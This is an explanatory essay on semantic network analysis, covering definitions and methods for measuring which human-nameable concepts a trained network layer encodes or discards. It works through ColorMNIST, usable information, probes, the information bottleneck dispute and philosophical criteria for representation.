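# Semantic network analysis: measuring which concepts a trained model encodes and which it discards

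## What is measured, and a small classifier to measure it on

Semantic network analysis examines a trained neural network to find out which properties of its input an internal layer retains and which it discards. These properties are concepts that a person can name, such as the digit in an image or the colour of its background. "Semantic" refers to these concepts, and "network" refers to the neural network. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020), a paper on convolutional neural networks for images, uses the phrase in a figure caption. It lists semantic network analysis there as one application of its method, alongside visualization and image editing, but doesn't define it.

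Linguists and psychologists also use the term "semantic network analysis" for the study of maps of vocabulary or memory, which doesn't require a neural network. In the networks that Christensen and Kenett describe, the nodes are words or concepts, and the edges represent similarity, co-occurrence or strength of association. For example, the nodes might be the animals that people list when asked to name as many as they can.

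### A network as a chain of layers

A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list x of 2,352 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The first layer of a neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The second layer does the same to the resulting list with its own weights, and so on to the last layer, which in a digit classifier outputs ten scores, one for each digit. Each number in an intermediate list is called an activation, and the unit that computes it is called a neuron. In a convolutional network, each neuron receives only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position.

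Now cut the chain at some layer. Everything up to the cut is a function Φ, and the list of activations at the cut is the representation, z = Φ(x). Everything after the cut is a second function Ψ, which turns z into the output. The whole network is then

f(x) = Ψ(Φ(x)).

Ψ has no access to the image except through z.

The weights start as random numbers. Training on a task means giving the network many examples with known answers, measuring how far its outputs are from those answers, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody specifies what z should contain. But if two images have different correct answers and Φ gives them the same z, Ψ will give both the same answer and get at least one wrong. To reduce the error, training therefore has to make z differ between images that have different correct answers.

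Two images with the same answer, such as a red 3 and a green 3, may have the same z or different ones, as long as Ψ outputs "3" for both. Dropping the colour helps because whatever Ψ learns from red digits then applies to green ones too, but a model that keeps the colour can also be perfectly accurate.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. Each network learned to name one of the three properties. They then used a linear classifier to predict all three from the network's upper layers. This worked better than chance even before training. Training raised the accuracy for the target property wherever there was room to rise. It lowered the accuracy for the other two, but they stayed above chance, so the networks had not completely discarded the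 information the task didn't need.

In a second experiment, shape and colour always went together, so either one was enough to give the right answer. AlexNet kept colour almost perfectly but shape much less well, and in some layers less well than before training. So a network may also discard a useful property if another one is enough to give the right answer.

Looking inside a model can show whether it ignores something it should use or keeps something it should discard. A classifier that relies on colour at the expense of shape can score well until it is given an object in an unusual colour. Rombach and colleagues found an example of the second problem in FaceNet, a face-recognition network that should give two photographs of one person nearly the same representation. When they reconstructed faces from its layers, glasses stayed visible at every depth, and editing glasses in or out noticeably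 changed the final representation. They took this as a sign that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who have just put on glasses.

We often cannot answer such questions from the output alone. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review from the car-parts industry, gives the example of a pedestrian detector. The detector reports pedestrians, but a safety assessor may also want to know whether it represents heads and legs.

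### Concept, invariance and preimage

A concept is a property of inputs that a person can name or show by examples. Schwalbe's examples of image concepts include a scene (rainy), an object (person), a part (leg), a material (wooden), a texture (striped) and a colour (green). Examples can take the place of a name, as when Rombach and colleagues defined "smiling" by pairs of photographs in which either both people smile or neither does.

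A representation Φ is invariant to a concept if changing only that concept in the input leaves the representation unchanged. That is, Φ(x) = Φ(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in that concept. Real activations rarely match exactly, so one usually allows a stated tolerance.

The preimage of a representation z is the set of all inputs that the network maps to z. For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness a and b, and a layer outputs their sum, z = a + b. The images (3, 7), (7, 3) and (10, 0) all have z = 10, and the preimage of 10 is every pair that adds up to 10. One concept is which pixel is brighter. Swapping the two pixels changes which one is brighter but doesn't change z, so the layer is invariant to this concept.

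Here z omits the difference, v = a − b. This is the left-out variation, a variable describing how inputs with the same representation differ. Together, z and v determine the whole image, since a = (z + v)/2 and b = (z − v)/2.

For a real network, the preimage is far too large to list, but the images that share a representation are still those that differ only in properties to which Φ is invariant. We can therefore study an invariance either by changing a concept in the image and checking whether z changes, or by holding z fixed and checking which concepts vary among the images that produce it.

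### Why reading single neurons is not enough

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a scheme with one unit for each entity a local representation. In a distributed representation, each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The idea of a local code in the brain is known as the grandmother cell, which began as a joke, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). Even the well-known "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

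One reason to expect distributed codes is that a group of neurons has far more joint patterns than neurons. Ten neurons that are either on or off can represent ten concepts if each concept has its own neuron, but they have 1,024 joint patterns. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) pointed out in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer filters than a complex scene has concepts, so the network has to use combinations of filters.

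One experiment compared the single filter that best detected a concept with a weighted combination of all the filters in the same layer, for each layer of AlexNet, using images labelled for 1,189 concepts. When the task was to tell whether a concept was present, the combination in the last convolutional layer did at least as well as the single filter for 88.1% of concepts. Most of the exceptions had very few training examples. For most categories of concept, accuracy kept rising until the combination held about 50 filters, but for scenes it stopped rising at about 15.

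Some filters were also shared by several concepts. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were each the best single filter for outlining 20 or more different concepts in images.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also requires that altering the neuron's activation change the behaviour associated with each concept.

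Polysemantic neurons do not mean that information has gone missing. Suppose that d is 1 if an image contains a closed loop and 0 if not, that c is 1 if the image is red and 0 if not, and that two neurons have the activations

n₁ = d + c and n₂ = d − c.

If n₁ is 1, the image may have a loop or be red, but n₁ alone does not determine which. If n₂ is 0, the image may have both properties or neither. The two neurons together determine both properties, because d = (n₁ + n₂)/2 and c = (n₁ − n₂)/2. The concepts lie along directions in activation space that do not coincide with the neurons.

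*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this case from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Both produce polysemantic neurons. According to the paper, nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

Single neurons now look somewhat more useful for explaining a model's behavior than their reputation suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". With the other neurons held at their average values, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the choice almost perfectly. This account is as compact as one based on specially learned units, though it still needs about 200 neurons to explain one point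 of grammar.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that the inputs that excite a neuron most strongly have about as much in common as those that excite a learned unit. This no longer held across the neuron's wider range of activity, where the inputs fell into several separate groups. A label that fits the strongest examples can therefore be wrong about the rest.

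So failing to find a "colour neuron" is poor evidence that a layer has discarded colour. One has to examine the whole vector z, and even then a concept can be easy to miss. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that one feature can account for more of the variation in a representation than another because it is simpler, more frequent or learned earlier. Methods that focus on the largest variation may therefore miss a feature that matters to the computation.

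### The running example: coloured digits

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Rombach and colleagues' version of ColorMNIST gives the strokes of each digit one random colour and the background another. The two colours are independent of each other and of the digit, so knowing that an image has a blue background doesn't help in guessing whether it contains a 3 or an 8.

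SqueezeNet is a compact image classifier, used here to name the digit in an image. The representation z comes from late in the network, shortly before the final classification. The paper's main text describes the layer as the last convolutional one, while its supplement specifies the penultimate "Fire" block, one of the small groups of convolutions from which SqueezeNet is built. Rombach and colleagues examined the network at 20 points between the start of training and step 40,000, which makes it possible to follow how z changes as the network goes from random weights to a working classifier.

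Three concepts describe each image: digit class, foreground colour and background colour. Only digit class matters to the task, and the colours are independent of it. If every 3 had been red, the network could have used redness to recognise a 3, and a measurement of colour would also have picked up the digit.

A network with random weights may pass on colour, because colour is present in the pixel values. Digit class depends on the arrangement of many pixels, so the network has to learn to extract it.

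Two questions arise about the trained network. Is the digit in z? And is the colour gone from z?

The first question can probably be answered in advance, because a classifier that names digits correctly must pass the digit through z. But this only shows that z holds as much of the digit as the accuracy requires, not how z holds it. The second question is open. Rombach and colleagues expected the network to ignore both colours, but noted that it could also carry colour all the way to the last layer and still separate the digits there. The network can't ignore colour from the start, because the contrast between stroke and background makes the digit visible, so any loss of colour must happen somewhere along the chain.

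Answering the two questions takes six steps:

1. Define what would count as "in z" and "gone from z", as both phrases allow several readings.
2. Choose the concepts, and build test images in which they vary separately.
3. Read each concept out of z, by training a small model to predict it from the activations.
4. Generate images that share the same z and look at what differs among them, because a small model's failure to find a concept does not prove its absence.
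5. Calculate how much of each concept z captures, so that one can compare concepts, layers and stages of training.
6. Test use, by changing a concept inside the network and checking whether the output changes, since Ψ may ignore what z contains.

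## What it means to say that a model encodes or discards a concept

"The colour is gone from z" can mean that z stays the same when the colour changes, that a certain kind of probe cannot predict the colour from z, that colour accounts for little of the variance in z, or that the rest of the network does not use it. A layer can pass one of these tests and fail another, so anyone who reports that a network has discarded a concept has to specify which meaning they intend.

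Here, a reader is any rule that predicts the concept from z. Some readers are as simple as a weighted sum of the activations, and others are neural networks. A probe is a reader trained on examples.

### Four definitions

Under the first definition, strict loss, the representation discards a concept if Φ(x) = Φ(x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in that concept. This is the invariance defined earlier. The representation encodes the concept if any such pair gives different vectors. With a tolerance ε, the condition for discarding becomes ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ ε, where the left side is the distance between the two vectors.

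The second definition is usable information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It starts from a class V of readers, fixed in advance. Each reader f takes z and outputs a probability for every possible value c of the concept. Its penalty on one example is −log f[z](c), which is zero if the reader gave the true value a probability of 1, and grows as that probability shrinks. Writing Z and C for the representation and the concept across the whole data set, the uncertainty that remains is the average penalty of the best reader in the class:

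H_V(C | Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[Z](C)].

The usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which z reduces the uncertainty:

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C | ∅) − H_V(C | Z).

The symbol ∅ means that the reader receives no input, so it can only output fixed probabilities. With two equally common colours and logarithms to base 2, the first term is 1 bit. Usable information is then 1 bit if a reader in the class can always name the colour with certainty, and 0 if none can do better than guessing.

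Xu and colleagues require every class V to include readers that ignore their input, so usable information, I_V, is never negative. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) therefore describes V-information as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information".

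The third definition, share of variance, covers two fractions that are easy to confuse. One is the share of the concept's variance that a reader can predict from z,

R² = 1 − E[(C − ĉ(Z))²] / Var(C),

where ĉ(z) is the reader's best prediction. The other is the share of the representation's variance that goes with the concept,

S = Σⱼ Var(E[Zⱼ | C]) / Σⱼ Var(Zⱼ).

Here E[Zⱼ | C] is the average of coordinate j over all inputs with the same value of the concept, and the sums run over all coordinates. If red and green digits produce the same average activations, S is zero.

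R² is a special case of usable information. Suppose every reader in V outputs a bell curve with variance ½, centred on a linear prediction ĉ(z). The negative natural logarithm of this curve at c is (c − ĉ(z))² plus a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so I_V is Var(C) minus the mean squared error, or R² × Var(C). S has no such link to prediction, because it depends on the scale of each coordinate.

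The fourth definition is use. Let z̃ be the vector z after an edit that changes the concept and leaves everything else in z as it was. The rest of the network, Ψ, uses the concept if

U = E[d(Ψ(Z), Ψ(Z̃))] > 0,

where d measures how far apart two outputs are, for instance in their ten digit scores. Making such an edit in a real network is difficult, and the section on testing use deals with it.

If a concept varies independently of everything else in the test data, strict loss implies loss under the other three definitions. No reader can predict the concept from z, the concept accounts for none of the variance, and Ψ cannot use it. The reverse doesn't hold, and real networks rarely meet the strict condition.

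### Why strict loss rarely settles anything

The two-pixel layer z = a + b gives the images (3, 7) and (7, 3) the same value. If the weight on b changes from 1 to 1.001, the two images give 10.007 and 10.003. If brightness takes whole values from 0 to 9, z now determines both pixels exactly, so the layer discards nothing. Training adjusts weights in small steps from a random start, so we have no reason to expect exactly equal weights.

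A function is one-to-one if no two inputs give the same output. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if a network's activation functions always increase, as the S-shaped function tanh does, then Φ is one-to-one on any finite set of inputs for all weights except a set of probability zero. This holds even if later layers have fewer neurons, because a few activations can carry a lot of information in their later decimal places. A similar proof now exists for language models.

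Mutual information with the input doesn't measure which concepts a layer encodes or discards. If Φ is one-to-one on a data set, I(X; Z) equals the entropy H(X) of the data set, whatever the weights are. If the inputs vary continuously and the activation functions are continuous, I(X; Z) is infinite. This is true even for z = a + b with continuous brightness, although that layer discards which pixel is brighter.

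Mutual information with a single concept is at least finite, since it cannot exceed 1 bit for two equally common colours. But it obeys the data processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on x can increase what it reveals about something else:

I(Φ(X); C) ≤ I(X; C).

If Φ is one-to-one, the two sides are equal. A trained network and one with random weights then hold the same amount of every concept as the pixels do, so the measurement cannot distinguish between the two networks.

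Networks can lose information irreversibly through ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or through pooling, which merges neighbouring positions. In practice, they may lose very little. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network with tanh activations and two pooling steps on MNIST, then kept only the sign of each activation. The entropy of these sign patterns over 10,000 images was still close to the maximum, ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21, in every layer throughout training, which means that almost every image had its own sign pattern.

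### The information bottleneck dispute

These difficulties were at the centre of a public dispute in 2017 and 2018. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed that training has two phases. In the fitting phase, layers gain information about the input and the correct answer. In the compression phase, they then lose information about the input, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this loss is why networks do well on new examples. Their theory came from the information bottleneck, a method of summarising an input by keeping what is relevant to the answer and as little else as possible. If the theory was right, we would expect a digit classifier to normally discard the background colour late in training.

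Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's evidence came from a small tanh network that sorted 4,096 patterns of 12 bits into two classes. For such a network, the true I(X; Z) is always 12 bits. They binned the activations by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and recording only which interval each activation fell into, and this gave them a quantity that did change.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reran the experiment and found the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression disappeared from the ReLU layers. They explained the difference with a model of a single neuron, h = f(wx). As the weight w grows, tanh maps more inputs close to −1 or 1, where they fall into the two outermost bins, and the binned information drops towards 1 bit. With ReLU, half of the inputs land at zero while the other half spread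 out further, so the binned information keeps rising, though the true information is infinite in both cases.

Saxe and colleagues also found that some tanh networks compressed and still overfitted, while some linear networks performed well on new examples without compressing. They objected to the measurement itself as well, because the bins are not part of the network, so their width is arbitrary, and because two linear networks that compute exactly the same outputs can get different scores.

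According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on OpenReview, the conference's review forum, that the critics didn't know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and again found no such phases.

Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden neuron, in both training and testing. Noise makes I(X; Z) finite and sensitive to the weights, because two inputs with nearly the same activations become hard to tell apart. In this setting they saw compression in a tanh network, which occurred because the activations for inputs of the same class had drawn together into tight clusters. They concluded that the earlier binned measurements had been tracking this clustering. A version of the network trained to keep its weight matrices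 close to orthonormal didn't compress, and was slightly more accurate (98% against 97%).

Lorenzen and colleagues then avoided estimation by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values, which made the exact mutual information computable and informative. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. So the original finding was not just an artefact of binning, but the critics were right that compression is not general. According to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the timing of compression also depends on weight initialisation.

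Saxe and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 inputs, of which only 30 mattered to the answer. They calculated information as though the layer contained a fixed amount of noise. The total information about the input showed no compression phase, but the information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while the information about the 30 relevant ones increased. Measuring only the total can therefore miss the loss of a particular concept, which is a good reason to measure concepts one at a time.

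Noise also offers a less arbitrary way to set a tolerance. In Goldfeld and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, networks made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. Differences in z that disappear under noise of 0.1 were evidently not needed for recognising digits, so one can reasonably treat them as lost for that task, though strictly speaking they are still there.

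### First example: a very faint colour

Take a layer with two coordinates,

z = (digit, 0.01 × colour).

The digit coordinate represents whatever the network has computed about the digit, and has mean 0 and variance 1. Colour is +1 for red and −1 for green. The two colours are equally common, and colour is independent of the digit.

The layer encodes colour under strict loss, because changing red to green moves the second coordinate from 0.01 to −0.01. The two vectors are 0.02 apart, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the layer would count as discarding colour.

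A reader that checks the sign of the second coordinate always gets the colour right, so usable information is 1 bit. Multiplying that coordinate by 100 recovers the colour exactly, so R² is 100%. But colour accounts for only 0.0001 of the total variance of 1.0001, so S is about 0.01%.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate reduces the reader's accuracy to about 54%. For a red image, the sign is wrong whenever the noise falls below −0.01, which is a tenth of a standard deviation below its mean. R² drops to 0.0001/0.0101, or about 1%, and usable information drops to about 0.007 bits.

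Limiting the class of readers can have a similar effect without any noise. Suppose that a linear reader converts a weighted sum into a probability, and that none of its weights may exceed 1. It still picks the right colour every time, but it gives that colour a probability of only 50.25%, so usable information is again about 0.007 bits. Accuracy alone would not distinguish this reader from one with unlimited weights. Such limits are common, and Xu and colleagues impose one on the weights of linear readers when they prove how accurately a finite sample estimates V-information.

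Whether the network uses the colour depends on its next layer. Suppose that this layer computes

w₁ × digit + w₂ × (0.01 × colour).

If w₂ is 0, changing the colour never changes the output, so U = 0, even though a reader can recover the colour perfectly. If w₂ is 100 and w₁ is 1, colour contributes as much variance to the sum as the digit does. The layer z is the same in both cases, so neither the full bit of usable information about colour nor colour's 0.01% share of the variance is evidence of how much the model uses colour.

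### Second example: colour as the XOR of two coordinates

XOR ("exclusive or") is a function of two values that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose z consists of two coordinates a and b, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose also that the image is red exactly when a XOR b is 1. The last three columns of the table show the outputs of two ReLU neurons that take a and b as inputs, and the sum of those outputs.

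| a | b | Colour | max(0, a − b) | max(0, b − a) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | green | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | red | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | green | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair (a, b) determines the colour, so the layer encodes it under the strict definition. But a has an average of ½ among the red images and ½ among the green ones, and the same is true of b. S is therefore zero. The best linear reader outputs a probability of 50% for all four combinations, which is chance, and the usable information for linear readers is zero. (If a reader only has to name a colour and gets no penalty for misplaced confidence, it can be right on three combinations out of four by answering "red" unless both coordinates are 0. So the choice of score matters too.)

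A small nonlinear reader does much better with only the two ReLU neurons in the table, whose outputs sum to 1 for red and 0 for green in every row. For a class that includes this reader, usable information is the full 1 bit.

Now let those two neurons be the next layer of the network. A linear reader of this layer can recover colour by adding their outputs, so the information about colour that linear readers can use rises from 0 to 1 bit. Total information falls from 2 bits in the pair (a, b) to 1.5 bits in the new layer, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) now give the same output. The total information about colour stays at 1 bit, which is consistent with the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes in its discussion of V-information that a feature creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable.

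Encryption is an extreme case of information that is present but hard to use. Xu and colleagues consider a text encrypted with a known public key. Unlimited computation could recover the original, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted text is just as informative about its topic. But a realistic reader can't use it until someone decrypts it. A digit classifier does something similar to decryption. The pixels already contain the information about which digit is shown, and the early layers rearrange it until a simple final step can identify the digit. Usable information is therefore a better measure than mutual information for following a concept through a network. A rise in usable information from one layer to the next doesn't mean that the network has added information that wasn't in the image.

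Use is harder to define for this layer than for the first example, because flipping either a or b turns red into green. Suppose that Ψ depends only on a. Flipping a changes the output and flipping b doesn't, although both change the colour, so it would be misleading to conclude that Ψ uses colour. If Ψ instead starts with the two ReLU neurons and adds their outputs, both edits have the same effect, and it makes sense to attribute that effect to colour. A test of use should therefore include more than one edit that changes the concept.

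### When does a model have a concept?

In machine learning, any vector of activations counts as a representation, so z is one in this sense. Philosophers usually require more. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) draws on Dretske's distinction between information and representation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system being involved. Likewise, a system can have high mutual information with a variable even though none of its states represents that variable. A state represents a variable, in this stricter sense, when the system's further processing responds to what the state is about. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) adds that a representation, unlike information in this usage, can be false.

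Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses a deliberately undemanding account in which a network has a concept if it has certain abilities, even without consciousness or mental states. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it, from its meaning. For a network, the meaning includes some of the concept's inferential relations, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A network shows that it has the extension through its patterns of activation.

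Both toy layers have the extension of "red". In the first, the sign of one coordinate separates red from green, and in the second, the two pairs of patterns do. Neither example includes relations between colour and other concepts, so neither provides evidence that the layer encodes the meaning of "red". Matching the extension on test images also may not show which property a coordinate responds to. If all the images are red or green, a coordinate that responds to red light and one that responds to the absence of green light sort them identically. Distinguishing the two requires other images, such as yellow ones, which contain both red and green light and so activate only the first coordinate. Räz makes the same point about a network that seems to detect airplanes but may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

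According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active together with instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For instance, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network could no longer solve problems that it solved before.

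The faint colour coordinate meets the first condition but fails the second if the next weight is zero. In the XOR layer, neither a nor b meets the first condition, because each is active for half of the red images and half of the green ones. The pair can still qualify, since a "part" may be a relation between variables. Freiesleben similarly concludes that trained networks probably learn some human concepts, but that the evidence is against individual units representing them. He also holds that learning a concept comes in degrees. For example, a child may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. A graded measure fits this view better than a yes-or-no one.

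*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives the most detailed criteria. It divides a system into an upstream part that produces the activations and a downstream part that turns them into an output, like Φ and Ψ. A pattern of activations represents a property in a given task if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform the task, and the activations could at least in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

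To test the information criterion, Harding looks for a probe that predicts the property well on new inputs. Success is conclusive, because

I(C; Z) ≥ H(C) − (the probe's expected loss),

so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of mutual information. Failure proves much less, since a better probe may exist. On the XOR layer a linear probe fails and the two-neuron reader succeeds. On the faint colour a probe succeeds easily without noise, and with noise the verdict depends on where one sets the threshold.

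The use criterion is met if the output would get worse when one reduced the information that an activation vector carries about the property and left the rest of the vector unchanged. This is narrower than U > 0, which also counts changes that make no difference to performance or improve it. Nobody knows how the downstream part of the model extracts the property, so Harding takes all plausible probes as stand-ins for that part and requires an edit that makes every successful probe less certain. She suggests that plausible probes should be linear and no larger than they need to be, but treats both limits as open to revision.

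When the weight w₂ is zero, the faint colour fails this test, because no edit to it alone can make the output worse. For the XOR layer, no linear probe succeeds, so there is no stand-in for Ψ and the test cannot be run, even if Ψ computes the XOR. Running it requires allowing nonlinear probes.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) warn in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that loose limits on how a system's variables may be relabelled can admit too many claims about what the system represents. They describe a circuit that compares four inputs. B₁ is true when the first two inputs are equal, B₂ is true when the last two are equal, and the final answer, C, is true when B₁ and B₂ agree. One version of the circuit calculates B₁ and B₂ and then C. Another calculates B₁ and C directly and has no variable for B₂. But B₂ is true exactly when B₁ and C agree, so a one-to-one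 relabelling turns the second version into the first, and interventions on the relabelled variables have matching effects. If any relabelling is allowed, the second version also counts as encoding B₂.

Harding's last criterion, misrepresentation, is meant to explain errors. Her example is a language model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. A representation is incorrect if it leads the downstream part to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. In the noisy version of the first example, the colour coordinate has the wrong sign 46% of the time. If the next weight is zero, this causes no errors downstream, so it isn't misrepresentation by this criterion. In the XOR layer, an error in either coordinate flips the colour, which counts as misrepresentation if Ψ acts on the XOR.

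All of this depends on the task. Suppose we attach a second output, which names the colour, to the first layer and give it a large weight on the second coordinate. The model then uses colour to name colours but not to name digits, although z has not changed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the criteria makes claims about representation much less general and so reduces their explanatory value. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The objection to including the task is strong if the aim is a general theory of what models represent. For checking a particular network, it seems better to keep the task in the criteria, because a colour that is harmless in one application may matter in another.

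### Naming the reader, the tolerance and the data

As the examples show, whether a model encodes or discards a concept depends on the reader and the tolerance, so any such claim has to specify both. A linear reader recovers none of the colour from the XOR layer, but a reader with two more neurons recovers all of it. The faint colour is perfectly readable without noise but almost unreadable with noise of 0.1. If the claim is about whether the model uses the concept, the relevant reader is the rest of the network, and the claim also has to specify the edit and the output.

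Whether a layer counts as encoding a concept also depends on the data. If every 3 in the test images were red and every 8 green, a reader could name the colour from the digit coordinate of the first example, even if the layer had no colour coordinate. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* makes the related point that the usual estimate of V-information assumes that the data for finding the best reader and the data for testing it follow the same distribution. For the same reason, an average over a selected part of the data, such as only the images of 3s, is not the V-information of that part.

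For the coloured digits, a complete verdict might be that a linear reader cannot predict the background colour better than chance from the activations of SqueezeNet's penultimate Fire block. The verdict would also state how much noise was added to the activations and that the colours in the test images were independent of the digits. Someone else can repeat that measurement, or replace the linear reader with a small network and perhaps find that the activations do encode the colour.

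## Choosing the concepts and building the test data

The program that paints the digits in ColorMNIST can record every colour it uses, so each image comes with a perfect label. With photographs, someone has to supply examples of what counts as a beard, a leg or a bedroom. A probe learns only from these examples, so it may learn something else they have in common instead of the concept.

### Ways to specify a concept

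The most direct way to build the test data is to label every input. According to Schwalbe, a label can mark a concept as present or absent, assign one of several classes, give a number on a continuous scale, or give several independent values, such as raininess and cloudiness for the weather. Labelling is slow, so researchers tend to reuse existing labelled collections. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that researchers have chosen test images almost entirely according to which collections have concept labels. The usual choice is Broden, which combines four image sets and covers more than 1,190 concepts.

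Unlike a label for "horse", a segmentation mask shows where the horse is in the image by marking its pixels. Masks take more work to create than labels, and they make no sense for a concept without a location, such as an image being in greyscale.

In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) reduced the manual work of making masks by using generated images. For some object classes, they outlined parts such as eyes and tongues in five images per class, then trained a small model to find these parts from the internal activations of the image generator, StyleGAN-XL. The model could outline nine parts in any image from that generator, and the researchers measured the area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle of each. The resulting 45 numbers per image can serve as concepts, but only for images from the generator.

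Pairs of images can define a concept without a label for each image. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) uses pairs that share the concept and otherwise vary. For example, pairs of photographs showing two animals of the same species define "animal species" without a list of the species. The difficulty is making sure everything else varies. If both photographs in a pair always come from the same zoo enclosure, the pairs define the enclosure as much as the species.

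When pairs are scarce, Esser and colleagues create them using two sketches that differ in the chosen concept. To define roundness, a user draws one sketch with mostly round curves and another with mostly angular ones. A style-transfer algorithm, which redraws one image in the style of another, then applies each sketch's style to every training image. Each original and its two new versions form three pairs in which roundness changes and the content should stay the same. This takes almost no effort, but the algorithm may also change texture or line thickness, and there are no labels to check whether it has.

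A concept can also be specified by its name alone. In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) replace labels with scores from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. They took 2,020 words from annotators' notes on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. For 36 of 40 object classes, their method ranked a known misleading cue, such as "door" for the class "doormat", among the 50 most important words. The meaning of the concept depends on what CLIP associates with the word, which may be a problem in specialised fields.

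All these methods start with a concept that someone has in mind. ACE, which Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), starts with the network instead:

1. Take images of one class and cut each into segments at several resolutions.
2. Run the segments through the network and group those with similar activations.
3. Treat each group as a concept, and score its importance with TCAV, which calculates how often moving the activations in the concept's direction raises the score of the class.

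*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that includes ACE, by default takes 50 images per class and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It then sorts the resulting 7,250 segments into ten groups. No one has to label anything beforehand, but as *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) points out, the groups still need to be matched with concepts that people recognise. Some segments are meaningless or contain several objects because ACE uses a fast and fairly crude method to cut up images.

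### Why concepts must vary independently

Suppose we have 1,000 coloured digits, and colour agrees with parity in 90% of them, so most odd digits are red and most even digits are green.

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | 450 | 50 |
| Even | 50 | 450 |

Suppose also that z contains the digit and nothing else. Repainting a red 3 in green leaves z unchanged, so the layer has discarded colour in the strict sense. But a probe can still learn from z to predict red for odd digits and green for even ones. These predictions are right for 900 of the 1,000 images, and the probe will do equally well on new images with the same correlation. So z contains about 0.53 bits of usable information about colour, out of a possible 1.

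The calculation is correct because the digit carries information about colour in this data set, but it would be wrong to conclude that the layer responds to colour.

If we paint the digits again and choose each colour independently of the digit, so that each cell of the table contains 250 images, the same probe is right for the 250 red odd digits and the 250 green even ones, and wrong for the rest. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, which is chance. A new probe trained on the balanced images can't do better on fresh ones either, because the digit no longer helps to predict the colour.

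Both tests are worth running because the first measures what the original probe relied on, and the second measures what a probe can read from z. If z contained colour as well as the digit, a probe trained on the correlated images might still rely on parity and fall to 50% on the balanced ones, but a probe retrained on balanced images would find the colour.

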